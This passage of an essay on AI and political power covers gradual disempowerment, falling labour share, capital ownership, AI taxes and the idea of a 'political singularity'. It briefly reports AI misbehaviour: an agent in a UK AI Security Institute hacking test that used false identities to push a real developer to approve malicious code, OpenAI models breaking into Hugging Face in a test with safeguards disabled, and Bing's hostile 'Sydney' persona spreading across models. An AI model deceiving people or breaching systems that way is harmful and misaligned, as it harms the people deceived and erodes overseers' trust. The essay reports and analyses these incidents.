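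In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar offers a less comforting explanation. Oil provides 30% of revenue in Norway, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, so perhaps Norwegian democracy survived because the country relied less on oil. With full automation, nearly all revenue would come from AI. We can't tell from these three figures which explanation is right, because a well-governed country also tends to develop other industries and collect other taxes, which keeps oil's share down. But no democracy has yet been through what Hadshar describes, and Norway's government still needs its citizens to work.

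### How losses in the economy, culture and the state feed each other

The oil comparison is mostly about governments, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider the economy and culture. They argue that all three serve human wishes reasonably well because they depend on human participation, and that its role is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems run without it.

The account begins with the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour around 60%. People can buy things mostly because someone pays them to work. As AI improves, firms that insist on human staff and human approval for each decision lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more attractive. At first, people may grow richer while their share of spending shrinks and automated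 companies do more business with each other. Later, people might be unable to outbid those companies for land and energy.

Culture has a similar hidden safeguard. Ideas have always depended on human minds, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually read most of what circulates, a belief could spread without benefiting people or even involving them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Newspapers wrote about it, the articles entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same behaviour in models from other companies. They admit that Sydney did little harm. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another, but people had to find it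 interesting first, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without them.

The state loses its dependence on people in three areas. Taxes come from AI companies, automated police and armies have no conscience, and AI systems draft and interpret laws that citizens can't follow without their own AI. Elections may continue, but politicians ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the law already is.

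Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these institutions restrain each other can also spread harm between them. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but a company that replaces its workers with AI has more money to spend on lobbying and shaping opinion. It gets weaker rules in return, which let it replace more workers. Attempts to fix one problem can also create another elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, it makes up for the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for income, which officials can threaten to withhold. If the state polices what AI does to culture, it gains control over what people hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever influences their opinions gains that power too.

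This shows only that the damage could spread, not that it would. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example of economic power influencing both politics and culture, which it did for decades. But governments in many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in restaurants. Doctors, juries and journalists who didn't depend on tobacco money made that possible, so the example suggests watching whether people in similar roles would still have independent incomes and sources of information.

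*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. But if progress stalled when machines could do nine-tenths of essential jobs, the people doing the last tenth could bring the country to a halt and would have more leverage than most workers have today.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is also not quite a theory of concentrated power. In its final stage, no human is in charge, and institutions run by AI pursue ends that nobody chose. Before that, however, the influence that most people lose goes to the few who own the AI systems or lead governments. Those few might keep it, or they might lose it in turn by becoming unable to refuse their AI systems' advice.

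### Who owns the capital

When labour's share of income falls, more goes to the owners of capital, which means land, buildings, machines and the companies that hold them. In the past, more capital also helped workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares capital to hammers and labour to hands. When hammers become plentiful relative to hands, each hammer loses value and each hand gains it, so the rich couldn't keep getting further ahead of everyone else just by accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel therefore think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it. If robots can hold the hammers, capital no longer needs workers in this way, and Piketty's claim becomes true.

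Suppose, using invented numbers, that the richest tenth of a country's people earn 30% of all wages and own 80% of all capital. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 10% and nothing else changed, the richest tenth's share of income would rise from 50% to 75%.

| Income out of 100 | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth, from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Richest tenth, from capital | 32 | 72 |
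| **Richest tenth, total** | **50** | **75** |
| Everyone else, from wages | 42 | 7 |
| Everyone else, from capital | 8 | 18 |
| **Everyone else, total** | **50** | **25** |

The average person in the richest tenth goes from having 9 times the income of the average person outside it to having 27 times as much, although nobody has bought or sold any capital. The other nine-tenths need not become poorer. If the economy doubles in size, they have as much as before, and if it grows tenfold, they have five times as much. A tax of about 35% on the capital income of the richest tenth, paid out to everyone else, would restore the original shares. The economic problem therefore looks quite manageable. But before automation, most people got 84% of their income from work, which they could withhold. Afterwards, even with the tax, they would get 14% from work and half from the government.

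The labour share has not changed so dramatically so far. Kulveit and colleagues call it remarkably stable over more than a century, whereas Carvalho cites research that puts it at its lowest since the Great Depression. Both can be right, because the recent decline is only several percentage points. Automation may explain little of even that decline. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and companies' profit margins.

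Workers might also see nothing alarming in their pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy average wages can rise while labour's share falls, and estimates that more automation would currently have that effect. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

Not every economist accepts that labour's share will go to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats that prediction separately from Trammell and Patel's other claim, that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found it hard to keep track of everything involved, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. The illustration above assumes the answer to the first of these.

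### An oligarchy without a growth takeoff

Carvalho makes the unusual prediction that extreme concentration could leave the economy smaller. He calls this worst case a tail risk and thinks it could happen without anyone intending it.

In Carvalho's account, governments that badly need growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also help to finance the companies, choose favourites among them and guard their secrets, until the industry and the state are hard to tell apart. Carvalho sees an early sign in Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build AI infrastructure that its backers announced at the White House in January 2025. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, the favoured companies buy up their suppliers and customers. They can also raise prices for the firms they don't buy, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt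 itself around their AI can hardly refuse to pay. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". Its owners could cut off a whole country's supply of machine labour, which would have the same effect as a national strike does now.

The second part of the argument is that the new elite would not need anybody else. A feudal lord was brutal, but he depended on the stewards, blacksmiths and peasants who kept his estate going, and he lived among them. A family with enough robots could live without such people. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays tax on the profits and wages, and spends the rest on goods that other people make. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that would build its houses, grow its food and teach its children. It would no longer buy or sell anything. If many families did this, trade would largely stop, GDP would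 shrink, and the government would have few transactions to tax.

Other economists have modelled the opposite outcome, in which automating the production of ideas makes income per person infinite within a finite time. Carvalho's objection to a growth takeoff is partly about measurement. GDP counts market transactions, so a palace that robots build and nobody sells adds little to it, even though the palace exists and its owner is rich. Real output would fall only if these estates stopped specialising and trading with each other, and it is hard to see why clever, well-advised owners would give up those advantages. A government that could no longer tax sales could tax the land and the robots instead, if it still had the power to collect.

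Carvalho's other mechanism is a decline in human skill. Google DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85% of them. A teenager who reads this may decide not to learn programming. The next generation of programmers is then worse, firms automate more, and AI overtakes people partly because people have become less skilled. Replacing them with AI would then add less to output than the word "superhuman" suggests. The logic is sound, but for the effect to matter, human skill would have to fall quickly compared with the rate at which AI improves. In Carvalho's example, the whole rise from 50% to 85% came from improvements in AlphaCode.

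The prediction about growth is therefore the weakest part of the paper, but the political argument doesn't depend on it, or on a monopoly. Carvalho thinks that if advanced AI were cheap enough for anyone to run, the leading companies would lose most of their control over the economy. But people with capital would still no longer need workers, and he expects that to undermine democracy however many companies sell the machines.

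### Elections that continue but decide little

Hadshar gives more weight than her co-author Davidson does to wealth and to the public's ability to understand events. She expects the worst outcomes to combine these factors with some open grabs for power. In her view, labour has been an unusually secure source of influence because a government can imprison people but can't confiscate their ability to work. The need for labour has also limited what money can do. A billionaire who wants a great deal done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do it and keep a growing organisation working. With AI, the billionaire could just buy more computing power, so wealth would turn into results, and results into more wealth, much faster than now.

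In the interview she describes how this could look in the United States. Nobody has a job, and elections take place on schedule. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from the big technology companies, and the systems favour people who approve of what those companies are doing. The candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments. Voters are getting richer and don't object. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what the country invests in and shapes what people believe, including whether they think AI systems deserve rights.

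Party insiders already influence nominations, and companies already lobby. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. In this scenario, unlike in the past, the public would have nothing to withhold as leverage. The scenario requires the oligarchs to agree fairly often, because if they quarrelled over foreign policy, for example, the losers would have a strong reason to tell voters about it.

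Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised what may be the best objection to the argument from lost leverage. Retired and unemployed people do no paid work, yet they vote, and rich democracies look after them tolerably well. Hadshar replied that only a minority of the world lives in democracies, that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read, and that she would rather not rely on powerful people's values.

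Pensioners show that a vote can protect people the economy doesn't need, but they live in countries where most adults work, where their children and neighbours staff the tax office and the army, and where nearly everyone expects to be old one day. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to join the people who live on payments. Qureshi herself found a slow version of the danger easier to believe, in which the present generation keeps its promises and a later one, which has never needed the public for anything, starts to question whether to keep them.

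### Whether voters could tax AI first

Voters still have their leverage now, and they could use it to secure a share of AI profits before they lose it. The methods exist. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, assess taxes on robots, on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. They also consider public investment funds and windfall clauses, under which a company promises to share exceptional profits. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must pass such a tax before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. (The paper weakens its case by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of both.)

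But if average wages rise for years before they collapse, voters will feel the least need for a tax when they have the most power to demand one. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing autonomous AI like harvesting a growing stock of fish, and find that the right rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. A patient society would let the stock grow and tax it more later, but that is sound only if it can still collect the tax then. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies would ease this conflict, because the public would have an early claim that grew with the companies.

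A tax also protects only the people whose government can collect it. Carvalho notes that an AI company can put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, so it reports little profit in the countries where its customers are. Kenyans can't vote themselves a share of American AI profits, as Americans might. Hadshar expects redistribution within rich countries but is much less hopeful about payments to poor ones, because rich countries could cheaply prevent many deaths abroad today and mostly don't. Drago and Laine add that governments compete, so any state that taxes its AI industry to support its people risks falling behind one that doesn't.

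Even a successful tax would not answer the objection that Kulveit and colleagues raise about dependence on the state. How serious that objection is depends on the form the money takes. A monthly payment that parliament sets each year gives the government a great deal of control over recipients. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, because the government would have to expropriate millions of owners openly. But the owners would still rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, and if machines staffed both, those claims would depend heavily on whom the machines obeyed.

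### Whether today's rich would stay on top

Some versions of the argument go further and claim that full automation would permanently freeze the present ranking of rich and poor. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes this in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay by Laine. He is answering the argument that nobody could rise by working or founding a company once AI does both better, and that everyone would earn the same return because AI would give them equally good investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and their order would never change.

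Alexander offers eight reasons for doubt, from human extinction to a life in virtual worlds where wealth hardly matters. The one he finds "pretty likely" is redistribution by voters. People who tolerate inequality while capitalism drives growth may feel less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and a high enough wealth tax would eventually make everyone equal. This assumes that votes still count, which is itself in dispute. He also notes that large families have often broken up large fortunes, but doubts that this would help much, since some of the rich would have few children. Space settlement is a more hopeful possibility. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so owners of new worlds would need settlers and might have to compete for them by offering good conditions. That would give ordinary people new leverage, unless the owners preferred to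 populate their planets with their own descendants.

One of his examples weakens his argument. He imagines early returns of a thousandfold a year and a basic income of $50,000 for everyone. Somebody who invests half of that income has $25 million a year later, while a person who began with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The saver is rich by any ordinary standard and far ahead of neighbours who spent their payments. But the billionaire still has 40,000 times as much as the saver, the same ratio as at the start of the year. If influence depends on being able to outspend other people, the saver has gained none relative to the billionaire.

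Laine later added a note to the original essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, saying that many readers had misunderstood it. His main concern was that society would have less reason to care about humans in general, and inequality between people was secondary. Most of Alexander's eight reasons don't address that main concern, because people could be equal and comfortable but still powerless.

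The owners of capital may also lose their position. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost its position to entrepreneurs who put capital to better use. If AI systems do the investing and managing, a shareholder who contributes nothing may keep legal title but lose control over decisions. Power would then shift to whoever directs the AI systems, or to the systems themselves if nobody does.

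## The singularity as a political event

Whether plotters seize power or it gradually passes to the people who own and direct the machines, the result is a change in who rules. Some writers consider that change the real singularity and care much less about how clever the machines are. The idea has no single author, and people use it to make three different claims. The first is that the important break is a transfer of rule, after which existing checks no longer bind the people who control AI. The second is that AI will upset politics before it transforms daily life, so most people will first experience the singularity as a political fight. The third and most sceptical is that the singularity is a story, and that belief in it already gives a few executives more authority.

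### What the executives said in 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Other executives are a little more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places us in the "foothills" of the singularity, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential". Anthropic says its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and adds that the industry hasn't fully automated that process yet,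 because people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers.

Marcus objects that none of these executives has defined the term and that, as far as he knows, nobody except him has asked them to, so he tries several definitions himself. If the singularity means that technology has escaped human control, he says we can still switch it off. A person at OpenAI launched the Hugging Face test with the usual safeguards disabled, and a physical firewall would have stopped the models. If it means that people merge with machines, that hasn't happened. If it means Good's machine, which surpasses the cleverest human at everything, Marcus points to ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage and counts at most two that current AI can do.

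He also denies that the future has become impossible to foresee, and one of Altman's predictions is some evidence for this. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and it did. If the head of an AI company can correctly predict what next year's systems will do, progress is not yet unforeseeable, at least to him.

Companies can define such terms when money depends on it. *The Myth of AGI*, from Tech Policy Press, describes a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, but it can be checked, while Altman's remark provides no test. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that, since Altman expects the transformation to begin while life still seems normal,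 he can treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

Marcus offers the reassurance that "we" can still switch the systems off, but he doesn't say who "we" are. The people who shut down the models in the Hugging Face incident worked for OpenAI. AI systems could remain under complete human control even if most people lost all control over the few people who controlled them.

### A transfer of rule

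Courts, elections and strikes restrain a ruler because the ruler depends on people who could stop cooperating. The writers who fear coups and those who fear a slow loss of leverage agree that AI could end this dependence.

The best reason to call this transfer of power a singularity is that it might be irreversible. Voters who regret the result of an ordinary election can reverse it at the next one, but a transfer of this kind could disable the methods they would use to reverse it.

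Prediction would fail too, though for a different reason than Vinge gave. We forecast politics by weighing the interests of parties, firms, armies and voters, each of which can obstruct the others. If none of them could obstruct the few people in charge, the forecast would depend on those people's characters and on whether they changed their minds. Political science would then be nearly useless, even if engineers understood the machines perfectly.

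In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion would probably bring down states or change their form of government. Agencies would need to rebuild their civil service rules, procurement and procedures from the bottom up, and Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Hammond regards liberal democracy as a by-product of technological conditions that happened to hold for a while. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, writes that he foresees three possible outcomes: a police state or Gulf-style monarchy, a failed state, or an open society with a highly automated government like Estonia's. His description of the hopeful outcome omits words such as "democracy" and "accountability", which Cohen thinks is no accident.

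Hammond predicts a failed state, in which nobody is in charge. This is close to the opposite of a transfer of power to the people who control AI. His historical generalisation, that technological transitions cause regime changes, also needs qualifying. Britain industrialised first and kept its crown and parliament throughout. It did change who ruled, by extending the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but that took half a century and much bargaining. The British case suggests that a state can survive enormous technological change if it has decades to adapt. An intelligence explosion that took months would not allow that time.

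Some versions of the argument contain bad arithmetic. Praxis Nation's *Singularity Politics*, a manifesto from a venture that wants to found its own city, predicts that $100 trillion a year in wages will pass to a few AI companies. World GDP is about $110 trillion. If workers everywhere received 60% of it, roughly the American share, wages would total $66 trillion. The companies could collect that much only if they charged as much as the workers they replaced. But the manifesto's political worry, that the few people who instruct the machines would have unprecedented power, doesn't depend on the exact sum.

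The more serious difficulty is the idea that rule would be transferred at a single point. Courts could lose control of an AI company while voters still controlled the government, or an army could automate years before the tax office did. The loss could also happen in one country and not in its neighbours. Davidson doesn't think it has to happen at all. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, he argued that AI could equally make democracies more responsive if they build institutions to govern it in time. The transfer of rule is therefore best understood as conditional, and people who believe in it can still disagree about how likely the conditions are.

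### Altman's gentle singularity

The most influential argument that the singularity need not be very dramatic is Altman's June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman opens by declaring that we are past the event horizon and the takeoff has started, then observes how little seems to have changed. People are amazed that AI can write a paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a novel. Altman expects the whole process to go this way, with each wonder becoming routine.

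He describes several feedback loops. Scientists have already told him that AI makes them two or three times as productive, and researchers can use it to improve AI, which he calls a "larval version" of self-improvement. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Robots may eventually mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. As machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. He thinks all this would look alarming from a distance but feel manageable to anyone living through it, because an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

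Altman is right about the curve, but it undermines his opening sentence. Exponential growth, as in the simplest case of Bostrom's model, has the same shape at every point, so no year on the curve is an event horizon. Growth must be faster than exponential to produce a special date. For example, if capability *x* grows so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², then *x* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. Altman claims both a smooth exponential and a threshold that we have crossed, which may be part of why Marcus called the post self-contradictory.

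Altman discusses politics only briefly in the post. He admits that whole classes of jobs will go, but expects the world to get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. The social contract would change gradually, and people would see how much it had changed only after a few decades. He recommends solving the alignment problem first and then spreading superintelligence widely at low cost, so that it is "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Society would set broad limits on how people use it.

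Altman clearly opposes concentrated power here, and he heads a company that might hold it. But his plan puts alignment before sharing, so the most capable systems stay with their developers during the first stage. He doesn't explain who could make developers share the systems afterwards, or how society would decide on the limits. In that first stage, a developer that sincerely accepted his plan would behave the same way as one that never meant to share anything.

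### Political conflict before anything else

The forecaster Nate Silver answered Altman in a 2026 essay, *The singularity won't be gentle*, arguing that people would feel the change first as political conflict. He made a broader complaint in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a conversation with the writer Jasmine Sun after her reporting trip to the Midwest. In his introduction, he wrote that Silicon Valley had become out of touch with everyone else's concerns.

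There is a good case for this. Altman reasons about society as a whole, which adapts and gets richer, but the losses fall on particular people. A translator who loses a career at fifty isn't helped by a rise in average wealth. People also react to what they expect, so workers who fear for their profession may start to organise years before it loses many jobs. Some disputes don't depend on superintelligence. A town can fight over a data centre's noise and its use of water and electricity before anyone has settled what its computers can do.

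The Industrial Revolution, which Altman cites to show how well people find new work, weakens his case. People did find new work eventually, but so many workers broke textile machinery that in 1812 the British Parliament made it a capital crime. Much of what now looks like smooth adaptation was the settlement of fights that did not feel gentle to the people in them.

Some people inside the industry have similar worries. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". His claim is close to Forethought's argument about institutions having too little time, but it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The political scientist Henry Farrell doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*,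 on the blog Programmable Mutter, he writes that we are entering a strange future that is neither normal nor the singularity as people usually describe it. He observes that social shocks that look very important to everyone else seem trivial to people who think the real danger is human extinction within decades.

This version might be too broad. Railways, nuclear power and social media all caused bitter political disputes, but nobody calls them singularities. A political singularity would have to be a conflict that parties, courts and elections could not settle in their usual ways.

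It also fits awkwardly with the fear of a transfer of rule. People who can still fight over AI have some power left, whether through votes, strikes or money. In Rose Hadshar's scenario, voters collect ever larger payments and stop caring that they decide nothing, and the transfer of rule is complete with hardly any conflict. If she is right about where the danger lies, years of angry politics would be a fairly good sign, and Altman's gentle version would be the worrying one. But serious unrest could give a government an excuse to take emergency powers, so conflict might also bring the transfer about.

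### The singularity as a story that gives executives authority

The most sceptical writers think the important change has already occurred, and that it has little to do with what machines can do. Their argument has four premises:

1. The prediction that superintelligence will soon arrive comes mainly from people who gain by it, and not from a scientific consensus.
2. It brings those people money and indulgence that they would not otherwise get.
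3. It takes decisions away from everyone else.
4. The authority that executives gain as a result is a kind of rule, and not merely commercial success.

O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, provides most of the argument for the first premise. He traces the prediction from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, through Good and an internet subculture around Yudkowsky, to Bostrom's book and then to company boardrooms. Donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for much of the research and helped its supporters into government. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers from early 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

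This is the weakest of the four premises. O'Sullivan's own history shows that the executives adopted the idea from people who had no AI company to promote, and he concedes that these thinkers clarified real questions about control. The survey respondents judged whether scaling up would be enough, which is a different question from whether AGI was near, since researchers keep changing their methods. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

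There is much better evidence that predicting a singularity attracts money. In 2025 OpenAI was valued at $300 billion after losing $5 billion in a year, and Anthropic at $61.5 billion after spending $5.6 billion more than it earned. O'Sullivan argues that ordinary business measures seem irrelevant if a company is building humanity's last invention. Axios reports that in 2026 a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Governments are also susceptible to promises about AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, partly from fear of Japan, spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative that promised broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute counts the initiative as a failure even by its own standards.

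The record on leniency from regulators is mixed. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strictest duties on future systems above a certain size and did less about present harms. That may be a fair complaint about priorities, but those duties fell on the largest developers, who had to share technical information with the government. If the executives told the story to escape regulation, it had the opposite effect until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At that point, fear of losing a race to China helped the companies more than fear of superintelligence did.

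The third premise is about who takes part. O'Sullivan thinks the word "alignment" makes the question of whose purposes AI should serve look like an engineering problem when it is a political one. Public debate can seem like a luxury if the alternative may be extinction, and delay can seem like one if a rival may get there first. He argues that citizens can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without understanding the software, just as they debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines. Hybrid Horizons' *The Singularity Already Happened* calls the result a singularity "of voice rather than capability". It describes a public conversation among five men, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about timing while treasuries and education ministries plan around their dates. No teacher, nurse or data labeller gets a similar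 hearing. However, the five are not all promoting AI, since LeCun dismisses the whole concept of a singularity as nonsense and Bengio warns of catastrophe. The essay also admits that parliaments, churches, unions and universities had lost their hold on such debates long before, so the executives only partly created the gap they filled.

### Whether that authority amounts to rule

The fourth premise carries the most weight, and the two scholars who have worked hardest on it disagree about what the executives want.

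Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that general AI is a "mechanism of corporate sovereignty". He defines sovereignty as final authority that derives from nobody else. Drawing on the geographer Joshua Barkan, he notes that states created corporations and gave them many of the rights of citizens without the matching duties, so a corporation can use its legal standing to undermine the state that granted it. Davis defines the singularity as the total merger of human consciousness with machines, and he believes people pursue it because they want immortality. A corporation already outlives its members, and if its executives could live on inside its computers, they would never have to hand their power to another generation. He thinks such companies might eventually escape state control altogether, and mentions artificial islands and privately owned cities.

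The immortality motive explains less now than it did in 2021. When executives announce the singularity today, they mostly mean that research is going very fast, although Altman's post mentions people who will "plug in". A company on an artificial island would also need chips, electricity and customers from elsewhere. Davis himself called his scenario possible rather than probable.

Cohen expects the rich to stay and rebuild the state around themselves. She defines oligarchy as extreme wealth that its owners use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She thinks technology oligarchs want a state they can direct but not a weak one, because they depend on its contracts, research and courts.

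She begins her account of how they gained this position with company law. Founders who sell shares in their company to the public normally give up some control in return for the money. Many technology founders avoided this by issuing two classes of shares, one with far more votes than the other, so that they could own a minority of the company and still outvote everybody else. Other shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a decision, but they can't remove the founder who made it. Google, Facebook and Palantir all have some arrangement of this kind.

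These founders also control systems that other institutions can hardly do without. Their companies store files for government agencies, run software for schools and hospitals, and decide which news reaches billions of people. They also have a continuous record of what their customers are doing, which the railway and oil magnates of the nineteenth century lacked. Cohen interprets the race to AGI as an extension of the same control, because AGI would replace the teachers, officials, judges and researchers whose moral objections might get in the way. She told an audience at Harvard Kennedy School that antitrust law does little to limit the founders' personal control because it is directed at companies.

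Cohen's argument fits some AI companies much better than others. Of the three frontier developers, only Google has the founder control she describes. OpenAI was one of her exceptions, because an independent board controlled it, and Anthropic is not on her list of dominant companies. But OpenAI has depended heavily on Microsoft for money and computers, and Anthropic has depended heavily on Amazon and Google. The people who make predictions about superintelligence therefore do not always own the infrastructure, which matters for deciding where the authority comes from.

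### A profitable prediction can still be true

Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that the prediction is false. Insurers profit when people talk about floods, and floods still happen. To find out whether the prediction is true, one has to look at the machines. O'Sullivan sometimes argues as if the benefits to executives were enough to discredit what they say, and calls Anthropic's concern with safety "theatre".

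One result from the summer of 2026 counts strongly against dismissing the claimed abilities of AI models as mere promotion. OpenAI says that its model Astra solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI told officials in Washington about this before releasing the model, which critics would expect to be a sales pitch, but mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025, with some justice, that companies measured progress with exam questions that had clear, known answers, but the problems Astra worked on were unsolved.

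The other result came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell AI models. During a hacking test with unusually loose restrictions, an agent built on one of Anthropic's models used false identities to try to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute knew of no resulting harm, and the loose restrictions make the case weak evidence about everyday use. But O'Sullivan had cited the institute as an example of public money spent on hypothetical risks, and in this test an agent actually tried to deceive a real person.

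The two results give listeners good reason to check the companies' statements about ability one at a time instead of dismissing them all, though neither proves that superintelligence is near.

The executives' behaviour is a less reliable guide. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day to concentrate on the future of AGI, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate research. Axios treats these moves as the clearest institutional sign yet that something extraordinary is coming. They are good evidence that these people believe what they say, but they also fit the critics' account, since Discovery Loop gets money and computing power because others believe it too.

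The declarations of 2026 fit poorly with one part of O'Sullivan's theory. He argues that executives always place AGI five to twenty years away, near enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. When an executive announces that the singularity is already here, people can check the claim now. Altman partly avoids this by adding that the singularity is gentle and hard to notice.

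### Power over infrastructure

The critics' better reply is that their case never depended on AI being weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, argue that the industry's plans would disempower much of the public whether or not the technology works well. The AI Now Institute, which published their report, thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Cohen likewise says the feasibility of AGI is not her main concern.

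Many present arrangements support them. In Amazon's warehouses, O'Sullivan writes, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their breaks and automatically dismiss those who fall behind. Software can do this without general intelligence. A government that keeps its records on one company's computers depends on that company even if the computers run only simple software. And when officials use a faulty system to decide on benefits or deportations, it may do more harm than a good one, because the people affected by its mistakes often cannot appeal.

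This is a strong argument for worrying about technology companies now, but the machines' abilities still matter. The infrastructure owners of 2025 still lost in court, and the AI Now Institute itself celebrates the judgment that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. A company whose machines could also replace officials, engineers and soldiers would have much less reason to fear such a judgment. If the prediction about superintelligence is even partly true, the owners Cohen describes are among the best placed to benefit, and the critics have more cause for alarm than they admit.

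The two camps also agree on more than their dispute suggests. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. He or she also wants some computing power in public hands and international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who worry about superintelligence would support these measures. The camps would disagree about what to do first, and about whether warehouse software or a future army of robots deserves more of legislators' time.

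### What would date the event

Each version of the political singularity should leave a different trace.

A transfer of rule would become visible when somebody tried to enforce a check on power and failed. Suppose a court orders an AI company, or a government that runs on AI, to stop doing something, and it openly refuses. If the legislature, police, army, customers and foreign governments all cannot make it comply, the transfer has happened. Temporary defiance wouldn't count, because companies and presidents often ignore a ruling for a while and then give way. Nothing like this has occurred with an AI company. The test gives only the latest possible date of the transfer, because the check might have stopped working years earlier, when nobody had a reason to try it.

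The singularity as a political event would date from the first national election in which views about AI outweighed older party loyalties, or from the first time a government fell over AI. To support Silver's claim that political conflict comes first, this would have to happen while employment and economic growth still looked fairly normal. If mass unemployment came first and the political crisis followed, Silver would have been right that the singularity was rough but wrong about where people would feel it first. Local fights over data centres are at most an early sign.

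The sceptics' event is the hardest to date, since Hybrid Horizons describes a slow narrowing with no dramatic moment. One possible date is the first time a government waived a rule or committed a large sum because of a forecast that only the companies could supply. That would not show how much of the executives' authority rests on the forecast, which is better tested by whether they lose authority when their forecasts fail. Marcus notes that Musk promised AGI by 2025 and was wrong. Musk remained one of the most powerful businessmen in the world, presumably because he still had his rockets, satellites and shares, which favours Cohen's explanation over O'Sullivan's. In 2025 OpenAI, with large losses and a larger valuation, looked much more dependent on people believing its forecasts.

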